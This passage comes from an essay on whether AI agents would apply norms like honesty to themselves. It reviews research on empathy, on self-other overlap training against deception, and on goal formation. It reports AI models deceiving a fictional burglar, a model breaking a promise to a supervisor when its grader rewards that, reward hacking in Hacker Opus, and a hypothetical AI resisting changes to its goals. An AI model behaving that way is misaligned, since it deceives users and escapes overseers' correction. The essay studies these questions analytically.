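This agent will always take some pleasure in other agents' meals, however many it watches. But it expects its own meals to bring only two thirds of the reward they actually bring. If we give it a third feature, "food eaten by me", it can put all the weight on that feature and predict every reward correctly, and it will then take no pleasure in other agents' meals. Empathy of this kind therefore depends on a limitation that AI developers are always trying to remove. Millidge suggests that more powerful models may have wider empathy because they form better general concepts, but he also grants that they may draw finer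 distinctions. The example suggests that the finer distinctions would override this empathy wherever they improve the agent's predictions of reward.

A mistake can also survive because it does little harm. Many adults wince when they see someone take a hard punch to the stomach. Byrnes points out that tensing your stomach takes little effort and offers some protection. If a flash in the corner of your eye means a blow is coming only 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing up fifty times to be ready once, so the brain shouldn't learn much from a false alarm. A commenter on Millidge's essay made the same distinction between flinching and changing one's plans. A harmless flinch might survive learning, but if an agent keeps giving up food to avoid the flinch, its rewards should fall and training should remove the behavior. The rats at the lever did go without food, so their behavior is hard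 to explain as a leftover error.

Sometimes the prediction is correct. Another of Byrnes's readers imagined a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, so that a child usually does better when the people around it are well. In the example, if the other agent always shared its meal and the watcher's portion was worth 0.5, the original weights would be exactly right until the sharing stopped. Byrnes remarks that driving a car was a bad idea throughout his childhood, yet he started driving without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. He sees no reason why care for others should persist after it stops being useful, when so many childhood habits are dropped at that point.

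Byrnes prefers the view that the brain can tell when a feeling is about somebody else, and then withholds the signal that would correct it. Millidge's reply to the chocolate objection was partly in line with this view. He thinks the correction often does happen, since people become hardened to suffering with age and experience. Where it doesn't, he suggests that another part of the brain may check whether the feeling concerns a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment, which would also explain spite. He had already written in his essay that evolution both strengthens and suppresses the basic effect. For instance, the hormone oxytocin increases empathy and is involved in caring for the young.

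One of Byrnes's readers suggested a compromise in which ordinary learning produces only the potential for empathy, and a little extra circuitry could make it last. Millidge seems to hold much the same view. He told commenters that strong training would probably erase the effect, and that he was proposing it as a starting point for designers to build something more robust, with most of the work still to do. Little of the challenge to step 6 then remains, because if a lasting motive requires either extra circuitry or a training scheme designed to preserve it, somebody has to build it in, as Byrnes said. But the compromise does make the task look easier, because designers could strengthen a tendency that is already there.

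An AI might also keep its early, mistaken empathy if its training stopped before it corrected the mistake. This would depend on luck, and the empathy would last only until someone trained the AI further.

### Using one's own brain to understand other people

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky trace human empathy to a peculiarity of our brains. Soares gave an early version of the argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), and both give a fuller one in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, our ape ancestors needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are complicated and hard to predict, but each ape could use its own brain as a model of another's, by pretending to have the other ape's beliefs and wishes and seeing what it would then think.

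This pretending was not completely separate from the ape's own feelings. When it imagined the mind of someone who had dropped a rock on their toe, it felt some of the pain. Soares and Yudkowsky call their story a decent guess and say the truth is probably more complicated.

An AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that it can use to model people, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has no toes and feels no pain. It has to learn about human beings from scratch, as things unlike itself. Soares adds that several separate parts of an AI might serve the functions that pain serves in humans. Even if the AI modelled people and itself in similar ways, its thoughts about a person's pain might not connect with whatever makes it avoid damage.

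Soares and Yudkowsky challenge an earlier step in Millidge's account than Byrnes does, because they doubt that the feeling would spread at all, whereas Byrnes thinks it would spread and then disappear. Millidge regards the similarity between an AI and people as an open question. He hopes that training on human writing, in environments that people have made, will bring the AI's picture of us close to its picture of itself. But he concedes that a program that runs across a data centre and can copy itself exists very differently from a creature with one body and one small brain. Soares offers a lack of empathy as one example of how a mind that works differently may learn something different from the same training, and says he isn't claiming that AIs will definitely lack it.

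The shared-machinery story has a weakness even for humans. A reader of Byrnes's essay described turning a losing game around at the last minute, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. The reader was simulating the opponent's feelings but not sharing them. So even though we use our own brains to imagine someone's feelings, something else must determine whether we respond with sympathy or glee.

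### Attempts to build the overlap in

If an AI won't keep this kind of empathy by default, engineers can try to put it there. An early attempt was Empathic DQN, which Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based loosely on the golden rule. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Empathic DQN uses two of them. One learns the ordinary, selfish values. At every step the program also constructs an imaginary scene in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and asks the selfish network how good that scene would be. The other network learns to predict a weighted average:

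empathic value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value after swapping places

The weight β measures how selfish the agent is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one route is worth 10 to a robot and 0 to the cat in its path, while a detour is worth 8 to each. With β at 1, the robot compares 10 with 8 and runs over the cat. With β at 0.5, it compares 5 with 8 and takes the detour.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, a robot shared a room with a randomly wandering cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived less well, partly because getting rid of the cat removed the only danger in the room. In the other world, a robot and a human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to its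 collector, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less than the one before, so hoarding was wasteful. The robot and the human split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5, and the robot took fewer than the human when β was 0.25.

Empathic DQN solves the correction problem by making the imagined value part of what the empathic network has to predict, so the network never learns that the cat's injury does the robot no harm. But the programmers had to supply the swap by hand, including a view from the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The method also assumes that others have the same preferences as the robot. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which wouldn't benefit a cat.

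Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create the overlap inside language models. They gave a model pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, they told the model that it was planning to steal an item and asked which room it would suggest to itself. In the other, they told it that someone called Bob was planning the theft and asked which room it would suggest to him. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts at one layer, without ever rewarding it for an honest answer.

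In the test scenario, the model competed with a burglar named Bob for an expensive object, and only the model had been told which of two rooms it was in. Bob asked the model where to look, and Carauleanu and colleagues counted the answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. They also tried two less similar situations, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all three models had deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training.

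| Share of deceptive answers | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after overlap training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after overlap training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

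These are large effects from about an hour of training on a single processor, and the two bigger models lost only a little of their general ability. Mistral's results are less impressive. It still lied almost every time in the treasure hunt, so what it learned was narrow. Its figures for the burglar test also vary between versions of the work. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

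The models probably did not come to care about Bob or about honesty. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would suggest the room with that object to itself. If training makes it treat "suggest a room to Bob" like "suggest a room to yourself", it will name the same room to Bob, and the answer will happen to be true because Bob wants the expensive object too. If Bob had wanted the cheap object, a model that had merely merged the two requests might send him to the wrong room, even though it would gain nothing by misleading him.

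Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still say where Bob believed an object to be when he had seen it somewhere else. Two of them always got this right, and the largest did 95% of the time. This shows they could keep Bob's beliefs apart from their own, but an assistant also has to keep his wants apart from its own, as Russell's household robot must when its owner wants coffee. A commenter on Millidge's essay had already warned that shared feelings may cause one person to take on another's wants. If your love of chocolate makes me want to eat chocolate, rather than want you to have some, we will compete for it.

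Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simple agents by reinforcement learning. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a red agent that didn't know tended to follow the blue one. The blue agent got a reward for reaching the goal and another for luring the red agent to the fake landmark, so it learned to head for the fake one first. The team then added overlap training while leaving the reward for deception in place, and the blue agent began to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. This is a tougher test than the burglar prompts because the rewards still favored deception.

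However, "self" was oddly defined as the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was out of sight, and "other" as its activity when the red agent was nearby. Making the two alike makes the blue agent take less notice of the red one. An agent that acts as if it were alone will go straight to the goal, and its follower will get there too. It no longer deceives because it is ignoring the other agent, which nobody would call empathy in a person. A more telling experiment would remove the overlap training, keep rewarding deception, and see how long the honesty lasted.

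Carauleanu and colleagues say that their scenarios were simple and that the method still needs testing on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. They also propose training an AI to represent its own preferences and its user's in similar ways, which would be closer to what Millidge had in mind.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, tested whether overlap would develop without training aimed at it. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Millidge had predicted that artificial networks would develop them if they learned in a world with other agents. Wyrick trained small networks on a game about two characters, Frog and Toad, and found units that responded similarly to the network's own distress and to the other character's. These units appeared when the game linked the two characters'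 fortunes and the network was small enough that it had to reuse concepts, whereas larger networks can memorise each situation separately.

These results support Millidge's claim that shared concepts arise because they are economical. But they are evidence against the idea that empathy will grow with the size of the model, and they fit the example in which only the cruder agent kept enjoying other agents' meals. Wyrick also trained the networks on examples of good moves rather than with rewards, so the experiment did not test whether their empathy would persist after the disappointment that Byrnes describes.

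### From another's pain to a norm

Even lasting empathy would not amount to a norm. Like Sympathy Reward in people, it would give an AI no reason to avoid a lie that Bob would never discover. Wyrick notes that strong affective empathy can also make people favour their own group, or avoid a suffering person to spare themselves. A commenter on Millidge's essay said they avoid thinking about slaughterhouses because the sight of one would put them off hamburgers. An AI that disliked the thought of Bob's disappointment could likewise learn not to think about it.

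It is also uncertain whose feelings an AI with sympathy would care about. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that it might extend sympathy to too few beings and treat people as most of us treat bacteria, or to too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A norm against deception can at least include a definition of whom it protects.

The spreading that Millidge describes also runs in the opposite direction from the one Byrnes's problem requires. It starts with what is good or bad for the agent and extends this to other people, whereas self-application has to start with a judgement about Alice and extend it to the agent. Overlapping concepts could in principle work both ways, so an AI that had learned from labelled videos to dislike Alice's lies might, for a while, dislike the thought of telling one. But suppose it then lies to Bob,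 he signs the contract, and the AI gets its reward. Its learned reward model now has evidence that Alice's lies are bad but the AI's own lies lead to reward, and can separate the two just as it separated the AI's own meals from everyone else's. The dislike would last only if the AI's own lies kept bringing it some penalty even when they worked.

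## What the argument assumes about how agents form goals

In the last example, an AI briefly disliked the thought of lying, then lost the dislike because a lie had paid off. Whether a real AI would go the same way depends on how agents come to want things, and steps 4 and 6 of the argument take a particular view of this. Step 4 holds that learning and planning do not by themselves change an agent's final goals. Step 6 holds that an AI will lack social instincts unless someone builds them in. Together they rest on five assumptions:

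1. Beliefs alone do not create final goals.
2. Goals grow out of a reward function, plus means-end reasoning about how to get what the agent already wants.
3. Capable agents preserve their goals.
4. An AI's reward responds to its outward behaviour and not to its thoughts.
5. Nobody writes social drives into the reward function.

### What beliefs and rewards contribute

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to run two learning algorithms side by side, one that updates its beliefs about the world and one that updates its desires. His example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes your beliefs but not your desires. If you try a new activity and love it, you gain a desire, and if you become depressed, you may lose some. Knowing about Kampala can still affect what you do, and might change which flight you book. On this view,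 an AI can likewise learn that people condemn liars and use that fact in its plans without wanting to stop lying.

The assumption is true of a machine with this design because only rewards can change the part that stores desires. But the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects an AI to have a single learned structure that holds both beliefs and desires, and today's language models look more like that. Their developers adjust the same numbers whether a model is learning facts from documents or learning from rewards which answers to give.

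An experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program suggests that this matters. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, they started with two identical models. They trained one on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then trained both on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards the first model took pro-American positions on government policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

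Both models also practised stating the preferences, so the documents alone did not create these values. But the documents determined which value each model learned from the same practice, so beliefs influence goals more than the Kampala example suggests. An AI that had read a lot about why people value honesty might need only a few examples to start valuing it. Li's team has not tested whether such values survive reinforcement learning.

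If beliefs don't create goals, Byrnes's candidates are the reward function and means-end reasoning. A machine that starts with no goals has few other sources for them except imitating people, which is why he treats language models separately. But a goal learned from a reward function need not resemble it. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small neural network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. When researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Reaching the corner and getting the cheese had earned the same reward during training, so the rewards could not determine which one the network would learn to pursue.

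Researchers still can't reliably predict which goal an agent will pick up in such cases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features affected which goals the agents picked up, which fits the maze example, where a corner is easy to notice.

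A norm could become a goal in the way the corner did. Suppose an AI earns its rewards by doing business with people who refuse to deal with liars. Honesty will be rewarded throughout its training, and the AI may come to want honesty itself, although nobody gave it a social instinct. Byrnes would answer that an undetected lie will eventually bring reward, and further learning will then favour whatever brought it. Whether the AI ends up wanting honesty therefore depends on how often lies are rewarded in training and when the training stops.

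### Why an agent would protect its goals

Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years leading a nuclear disarmament project when somebody offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that will leave him at peace with the world as it is. He will refuse, because the project will suffer if he stops caring. An AI that is trying to get Bob's signature has the same reason to refuse to be given an aversion to lying, if lying is the easiest way to get the signature.

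An AI in training could protect its goals indirectly by avoiding situations that would change what it wants, just as Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. It might also hack into itself to make its desires update more slowly, which would be much easier than brain surgery is for humans.

Byrnes thinks this reasoning can be taken too far, and calls goal preservation "merely a very strong default". An AI with desires about the distant future may also have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. He gives people as an example. Radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they turn conservative in old age, yet adults are often pleased with how their values have changed. He concedes that a cynic would say these adults are rationalising something they couldn't have prevented. An AI might also want to prevent a change and be unable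 to.

### Changes that the agent does not choose

Goal preservation concerns changes an agent would make on purpose, as does Byrnes's claim that most agents would almost definitely not find it useful to change their goals. If he is right, an AI will seldom *decide* to start caring about honesty. Training might still make it care, because developers alter an AI after each round of scoring whether or not the change serves its current goals.

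A child bitten by a dog may fear dogs for years without ever judging that the fear would be useful. Similarly, suppose an AI lies to Bob during training, and a supervisor catches the lie and scores it −1. The resulting update makes lying less attractive to the AI next time, even though the AI had no use for this aversion and would have refused it if given the choice.

Byrnes accepts that rewards change desires through his second learning algorithm, so step 4 is true only if "learning" means learning about the world. If it also includes learning from reward, step 4 is false by his own account. The conclusion that an AI won't apply norms to itself must then rest much more on a claim about which rewards the AI will get than on the nature of learning and planning.

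Goal preservation has no effect until an AI can foresee that training will change it and can resist the change. If training has already made the AI honest by then, goal preservation will help keep it honest. Byrnes notes that alignment researchers have hoped an AI would protect good motives this way, and have also feared that it would protect bad ones.

### Three kinds of AI

People are more relaxed about changing their goals than a planning agent should be. To explain this, Byrnes points out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that an AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep wanting this until it succeeds, because the desire helps bring the cure about. An ordinary planning agent has no other reason to care what it wants, so its preferences about its desires just follow from those desires.

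On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward gives people another reason to want certain desires, so they mostly want the ones that would impress the people they admire. If their friends admire people who can change their minds, they will want to be like that too, which gives them no particular reason to keep their present goals. When people reflect, their wishes about their desires can work against a desire such as a craving for sweets and change their behaviour a lot. Byrnes expects that, after reflection, an AI without Approval Reward would have the same goals and better plans for achieving them.

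Some preferences about one's own desires don't depend on Approval Reward. A man who wishes he didn't want cigarettes may only be worried about his lungs. Byrnes says that such preferences come mostly, but not exclusively, from Approval Reward. An AI with several goals could likewise want to be rid of one of its desires. But it would want to be rid of its readiness to lie only if lying interfered with something else it wanted, and its honesty would then be instrumental.

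Byrnes applies this account to three kinds of AI, and the argument fares differently in each.

| Kind of AI | Would it have anything like Approval Reward? | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | To some extent, from imitating people | Undecided |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Only if programmers write it into the reward function | Yes, as a default |
| Idealised utility maximiser | No, the framework has no place for it | Yes, but largely by definition |

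A utility maximiser is a theoretical agent that assigns a value to every outcome and takes the action with the highest expected value. As far as Byrnes can tell, Approval Reward does not fit into this framework under the usual assumptions. The argument holds here mainly because theorists give the agent fixed goals from the start. They could also give it a goal that counts "I lied" as a terrible outcome. Kokotajlo observes that the framework can represent almost any behaviour, but in practice leads people to imagine agents that pursue long-term goals without principles such as honesty or promise-keeping.

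Byrnes made the argument with reinforcement-learning agents in mind. He expects AGI to take roughly this form, as do the computer scientists David Silver, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. The argument holds for such an agent unless some other part of its training has the same effect as Approval Reward.

Language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes writes "Beats me" about who is right, and he stays out of the debate because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI. That expectation has become harder to defend. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and the systems involved grew out of language models. The case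 of language models, which Byrnes leaves undecided, may therefore be the most important one.

### What programmers could reward

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show why it matters whether a reward function can respond to thoughts. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that, on the first day, would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. Omega comes back every day with a worse bargain. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

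By contrast, an AI in training that breaks small rules without getting caught becomes more likely to break bigger ones, because each success brings it reward. Byrnes attributes the difference to his compassion, which makes the thought of suffering aliens as unpleasant to him as a stubbed toe. The AI has no comparable reaction, because its reward function can't detect rules it breaks in secret.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains an AI's actions more than its motives. An AI that always tells the truth under supervision might want to be honest or might want to please its supervisor. Rewarding its behaviour can't guarantee the honest motive, but doesn't rule it out either, at least until a lie earns a reward that the truth would not have.

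Rewards can also have wide effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the researchers added a small share of realistic conversations testing truthfulness, fairness and similar traits to a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. Later harmful training did less damage than it did to an ordinary model. So the rewards had reinforced something general. The benchmarks can't show whether this was a wish to be honest or a better sense of what graders like, since either would raise the scores.

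Developers can also try to reward thoughts. Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that companies will score this reasoning against written rules. But writing is also outward behaviour, so a model may learn to leave unwelcome thoughts out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it wrote nothing about one. A reward that depended on such internal activity would be closer to what Byrnes thinks the brain does.

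The argument assumes that nobody will write social drives into an AI's reward function, which is a forecast about what engineers will do. Byrnes gives several reasons for this forecast. Nobody knows how to write such drives, and AIs don't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Even if the approach could work, competition might discourage companies from trying it. If the forecast is wrong, the argument isn't refuted, because it makes an exception for AIs with such drives, but we could no longer use it to predict how the AIs that companies actually build will behave.

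Companies already use partial substitutes. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second network that rates its work. If the second network predicts what people would approve of, the agent's reward depends partly on human approval. But the network rates the finished work, so the agent is in much the same position as the robot with the secret button.

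### Other accounts of how values form

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also traces values to past rewards, but it describes them as many separate habits, or "shards", that particular situations set off. In one of Turner's examples, which Betley (2026) repeats in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, an AI rewarded for tidying up may contain a computation that makes it grab rubbish it detects near the centre of its view. Reward strengthened this computation, but the AI need not want reward or even have a concept of it. As the AI learns to plan, its habits also begin to influence its plans.

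On this theory, an AI need not have one consistent set of final goals. "Do not deceive" could be a habit triggered by a customer's direct question but not by an anonymous web form. The AI would then apply the norm to itself in some situations but not others, as many people do.

Byrnes mentions shard theory only in passing, as one of several explanations of human decency that he finds wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. On this question, though, his account is closer to shard theory than this dismissal suggests. Shards form through reward, so an AI that merely watches Alice deceive Bob would not form one against deceiving people. Shard theory gives more reason for hope than Byrnes's account only if ordinary training often rewards honesty, and even then the AI's honesty may be inconsistent.

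Millidge, whose account of empathy also relied on ordinary learning, holds that culture and explicit reasoning extend people's values well beyond their instincts. A person may give up meat because of an argument in a book, or care about press freedom in a country they have never visited, though no instinct is about either of these. If words and arguments can shape people's values this much, an AI that has absorbed the same words and arguments might develop similar values.

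Byrnes could reply that the argument in the book worked because the reader already cared about suffering, or wanted to be someone who acts on good arguments. Reasoning can extend a value to new cases only if the agent already holds that value. This reply is good for an agent that begins with no values, but weaker for an AI whose training has given it some concern for people, since reasoning might extend that concern further than its developers planned.

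Kokotajlo includes such moral reasoning in a list of goals that a trained AI might end up with. He and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined an AI able to do the work of a research engineer. Its company rewards it mainly for completing tasks, but also trains it to follow a written specification with rules like "Always be honest". Each of the three forecasters estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in the AI's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the estimates don't have to add up to 100%.

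| Kind of goal | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or are useful for most goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else, including goals from moral reasoning or science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |
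| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted compromise between goals | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on the forecast together, but Kokotajlo's probability that reward would become a prominent goal was ten times Larsen's. The evidence in April 2025 therefore left a great deal to judgement. The argument for reward becoming a goal is that an AI is most likely to get reward if it tries to. But most people are not obsessed with whatever trains their brains, with exceptions such as heroin addicts.

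People debating whether an AI will apply a norm to itself can easily overlook the possibility that it will learn a distorted goal. An AI might sincerely hold itself to "Always be honest" but learn a convenient reading of it that allows misleading statements if they are literally true. Kokotajlo suggests that training will favour such a reading if it makes tasks easier to complete.

All three forecasters put at least 80% probability on an AI having different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that thinks of itself as following the specification but usually persuades itself that this means doing whatever gets rewarded. It obeys against its own interests only where the specification is explicit. He compares it to someone who thinks of himself as an altruist, spends his days on his career, and would still make a large sacrifice to save a child drowning in front of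 him.

### What reinforcement learning does to existing motives

By late 2026, researchers could describe some of this process mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the team thinks measurements give researchers common ground for testing them.

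*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution. It splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average = selection + transmission

Selection is the part of the change that comes from training making some responses more common than others, and transmission is the part that comes from the trait itself changing within responses. Suppose that 60% of a model's responses in a negotiation are deceptive, and that training multiplies the weight of each deceptive response by 1.5 and leaves the weight of honest ones unchanged. Deceptive responses then make up 0.9 of a total weight of 1.3, or 69%. That rise of nine percentage points is all due to selection, and it doesn't require the model to have any opinion about deception.

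To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. In one experiment, they held each response's trait score fixed to isolate the effect of selection, and trained for 20 steps. Whether a feature initially correlated with correct answers was associated with whether it then rose or fell, although the size of the change varied. These features are very different from values, but the experiment supports the claim that training can spread a trait without the model choosing it.

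A trait's starting level also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a method in which a model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. In each round, the strength of the model's tendency towards a behaviour grows by

k × share of attempts with the behaviour × their average advantage

where k is a constant and the advantage is how far an attempt scores above its group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose that lies beat honest answers by one standard deviation. If half of the attempts contain a lie, the lies will average 0.5 above the mean, and the tendency to lie will grow by 0.25k. If only 1% contain one, the lies will average 0.99 above the mean, but the tendency will grow by only about 0.01k. If the model never lies, it won't grow at all.

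Likewise, reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive to be honest for its own sake only if that motive already shows up in some attempts and those attempts score well. Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts its behaviour afterwards, but behaviours can become much more or less common during training. Their predictions improved when they also considered how well each behaviour scored.

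Seeking reward has an advantage over honesty in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training may reinforce a single goal in more contexts if that goal applies in all of them. Working out what the grader wants helps with nearly every task, whereas honesty helps with some and hinders others. But *Physics of RL* argues that although training always favours reward-seeking to some extent, a model need not become a reward-seeker even if it is trained forever.

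### Whether models come to serve the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure whether this happens. A model whose goal is to serve its developers behaves the same as one whose goal is to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers), as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the team changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed.

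Researchers wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The two parties needed opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The documents never described how AIs behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

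The team first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies favored the grader more, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

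In one test involving a norm, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

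The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late copy could keep a promise, and usually did when it believed the grader would reward that. The result also weakens the case that imitating people will be enough, because o3 had learned from human writing before this training began. Christiano similarly thinks that current methods in general produce models whose goal is to score highly, and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

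The numbers warrant caution for several reasons. These copies of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from models that companies release. In the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they repeatedly mentioned honesty. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party. They also treat reward-seeking as behaviour on a particular kind of task, and don't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

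The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Differences in the amount or kind of training might explain the result, but one failed replication from a course project isn't enough to establish the cause.

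Even a model that seeks reward may do so only in certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks. But when no hacking, benchmark or grading was involved, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view.

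Shard theory would lead us to expect this sort of divided character. It doesn't always happen. Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general. Where it does happen, it reverses the usual worry about supervision. Hacker Opus behaved worst when it could see that something was scoring it, unlike the driver in Hart's example, who behaves well when he thinks the police are watching.

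## Whether consistency or self-interest would make an agent adopt the norm

If the argument so far is right, an AI will hold itself to a norm only if its makers build in a suitable motive or its training happens to produce one. Two much older ideas, neither of which requires the AI to feel anything about Bob, suggest that it might do so anyway. One is that an AI would be reasoning badly if it condemned Alice's lie and then told the same lie itself, and a sufficiently clever AI would notice the mistake. The other is that honesty serves an agent's own interests, so an AI would have a reason to be honest whatever its goals were.

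### One rule for every rational being

Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the command "You ought not to lie" is valid "not merely for human beings" but for other rational beings too. On his view, its authority comes from reason alone, and a rule that rested even partly on facts about people might be useful but could never be a moral law. If Kant is right, an AI's lack of social instincts would not exempt it, because those instincts are not what makes lying wrong. Rini points out in *Raising good robots* that Kant excluded animals from rational agency because they act from instinct, but that a robot that made reasoned choices would come under the same rules as we do.

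However, Kant's claim is about whom the command binds, not who will obey it. He says in the same passage that human beings can grasp the idea of acting from pure reason but find it hard to live by because they have so many inclinations. An AI that wants Bob's signature might have the same difficulty. Byrnes could agree with Kant that the AI ought not to lie and still predict that it will lie.

R. M. Hare, who held that a sincere "ought" carries a desire to act, tried to show that moral language constrains the agents who use it. He argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case that is like it in the relevant respects, and that a change in who is involved is not a relevant difference. He called this universalizability. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the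 law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A in prison", there may be no way to argue with him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should imprison him, and he is unlikely to accept that. The argument applies even if B isn't in debt, because the principle also covers what should happen to him if he ever were.

Applied to the AI, the argument from consistency runs like this:

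1. Alice ought not to deceive Bob.
2. If Alice ought not to deceive Bob, then nobody in a relevantly similar situation ought to deceive him.
3. I am in a relevantly similar situation.
4. So I ought not to deceive Bob.
5. So I have some motive not to deceive him.

An AI that accepts line 2 could still avoid the conclusion by declining to assert line 1, denying line 3, or accepting line 4 without being motivated by it.

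### An AI that only reports the norm

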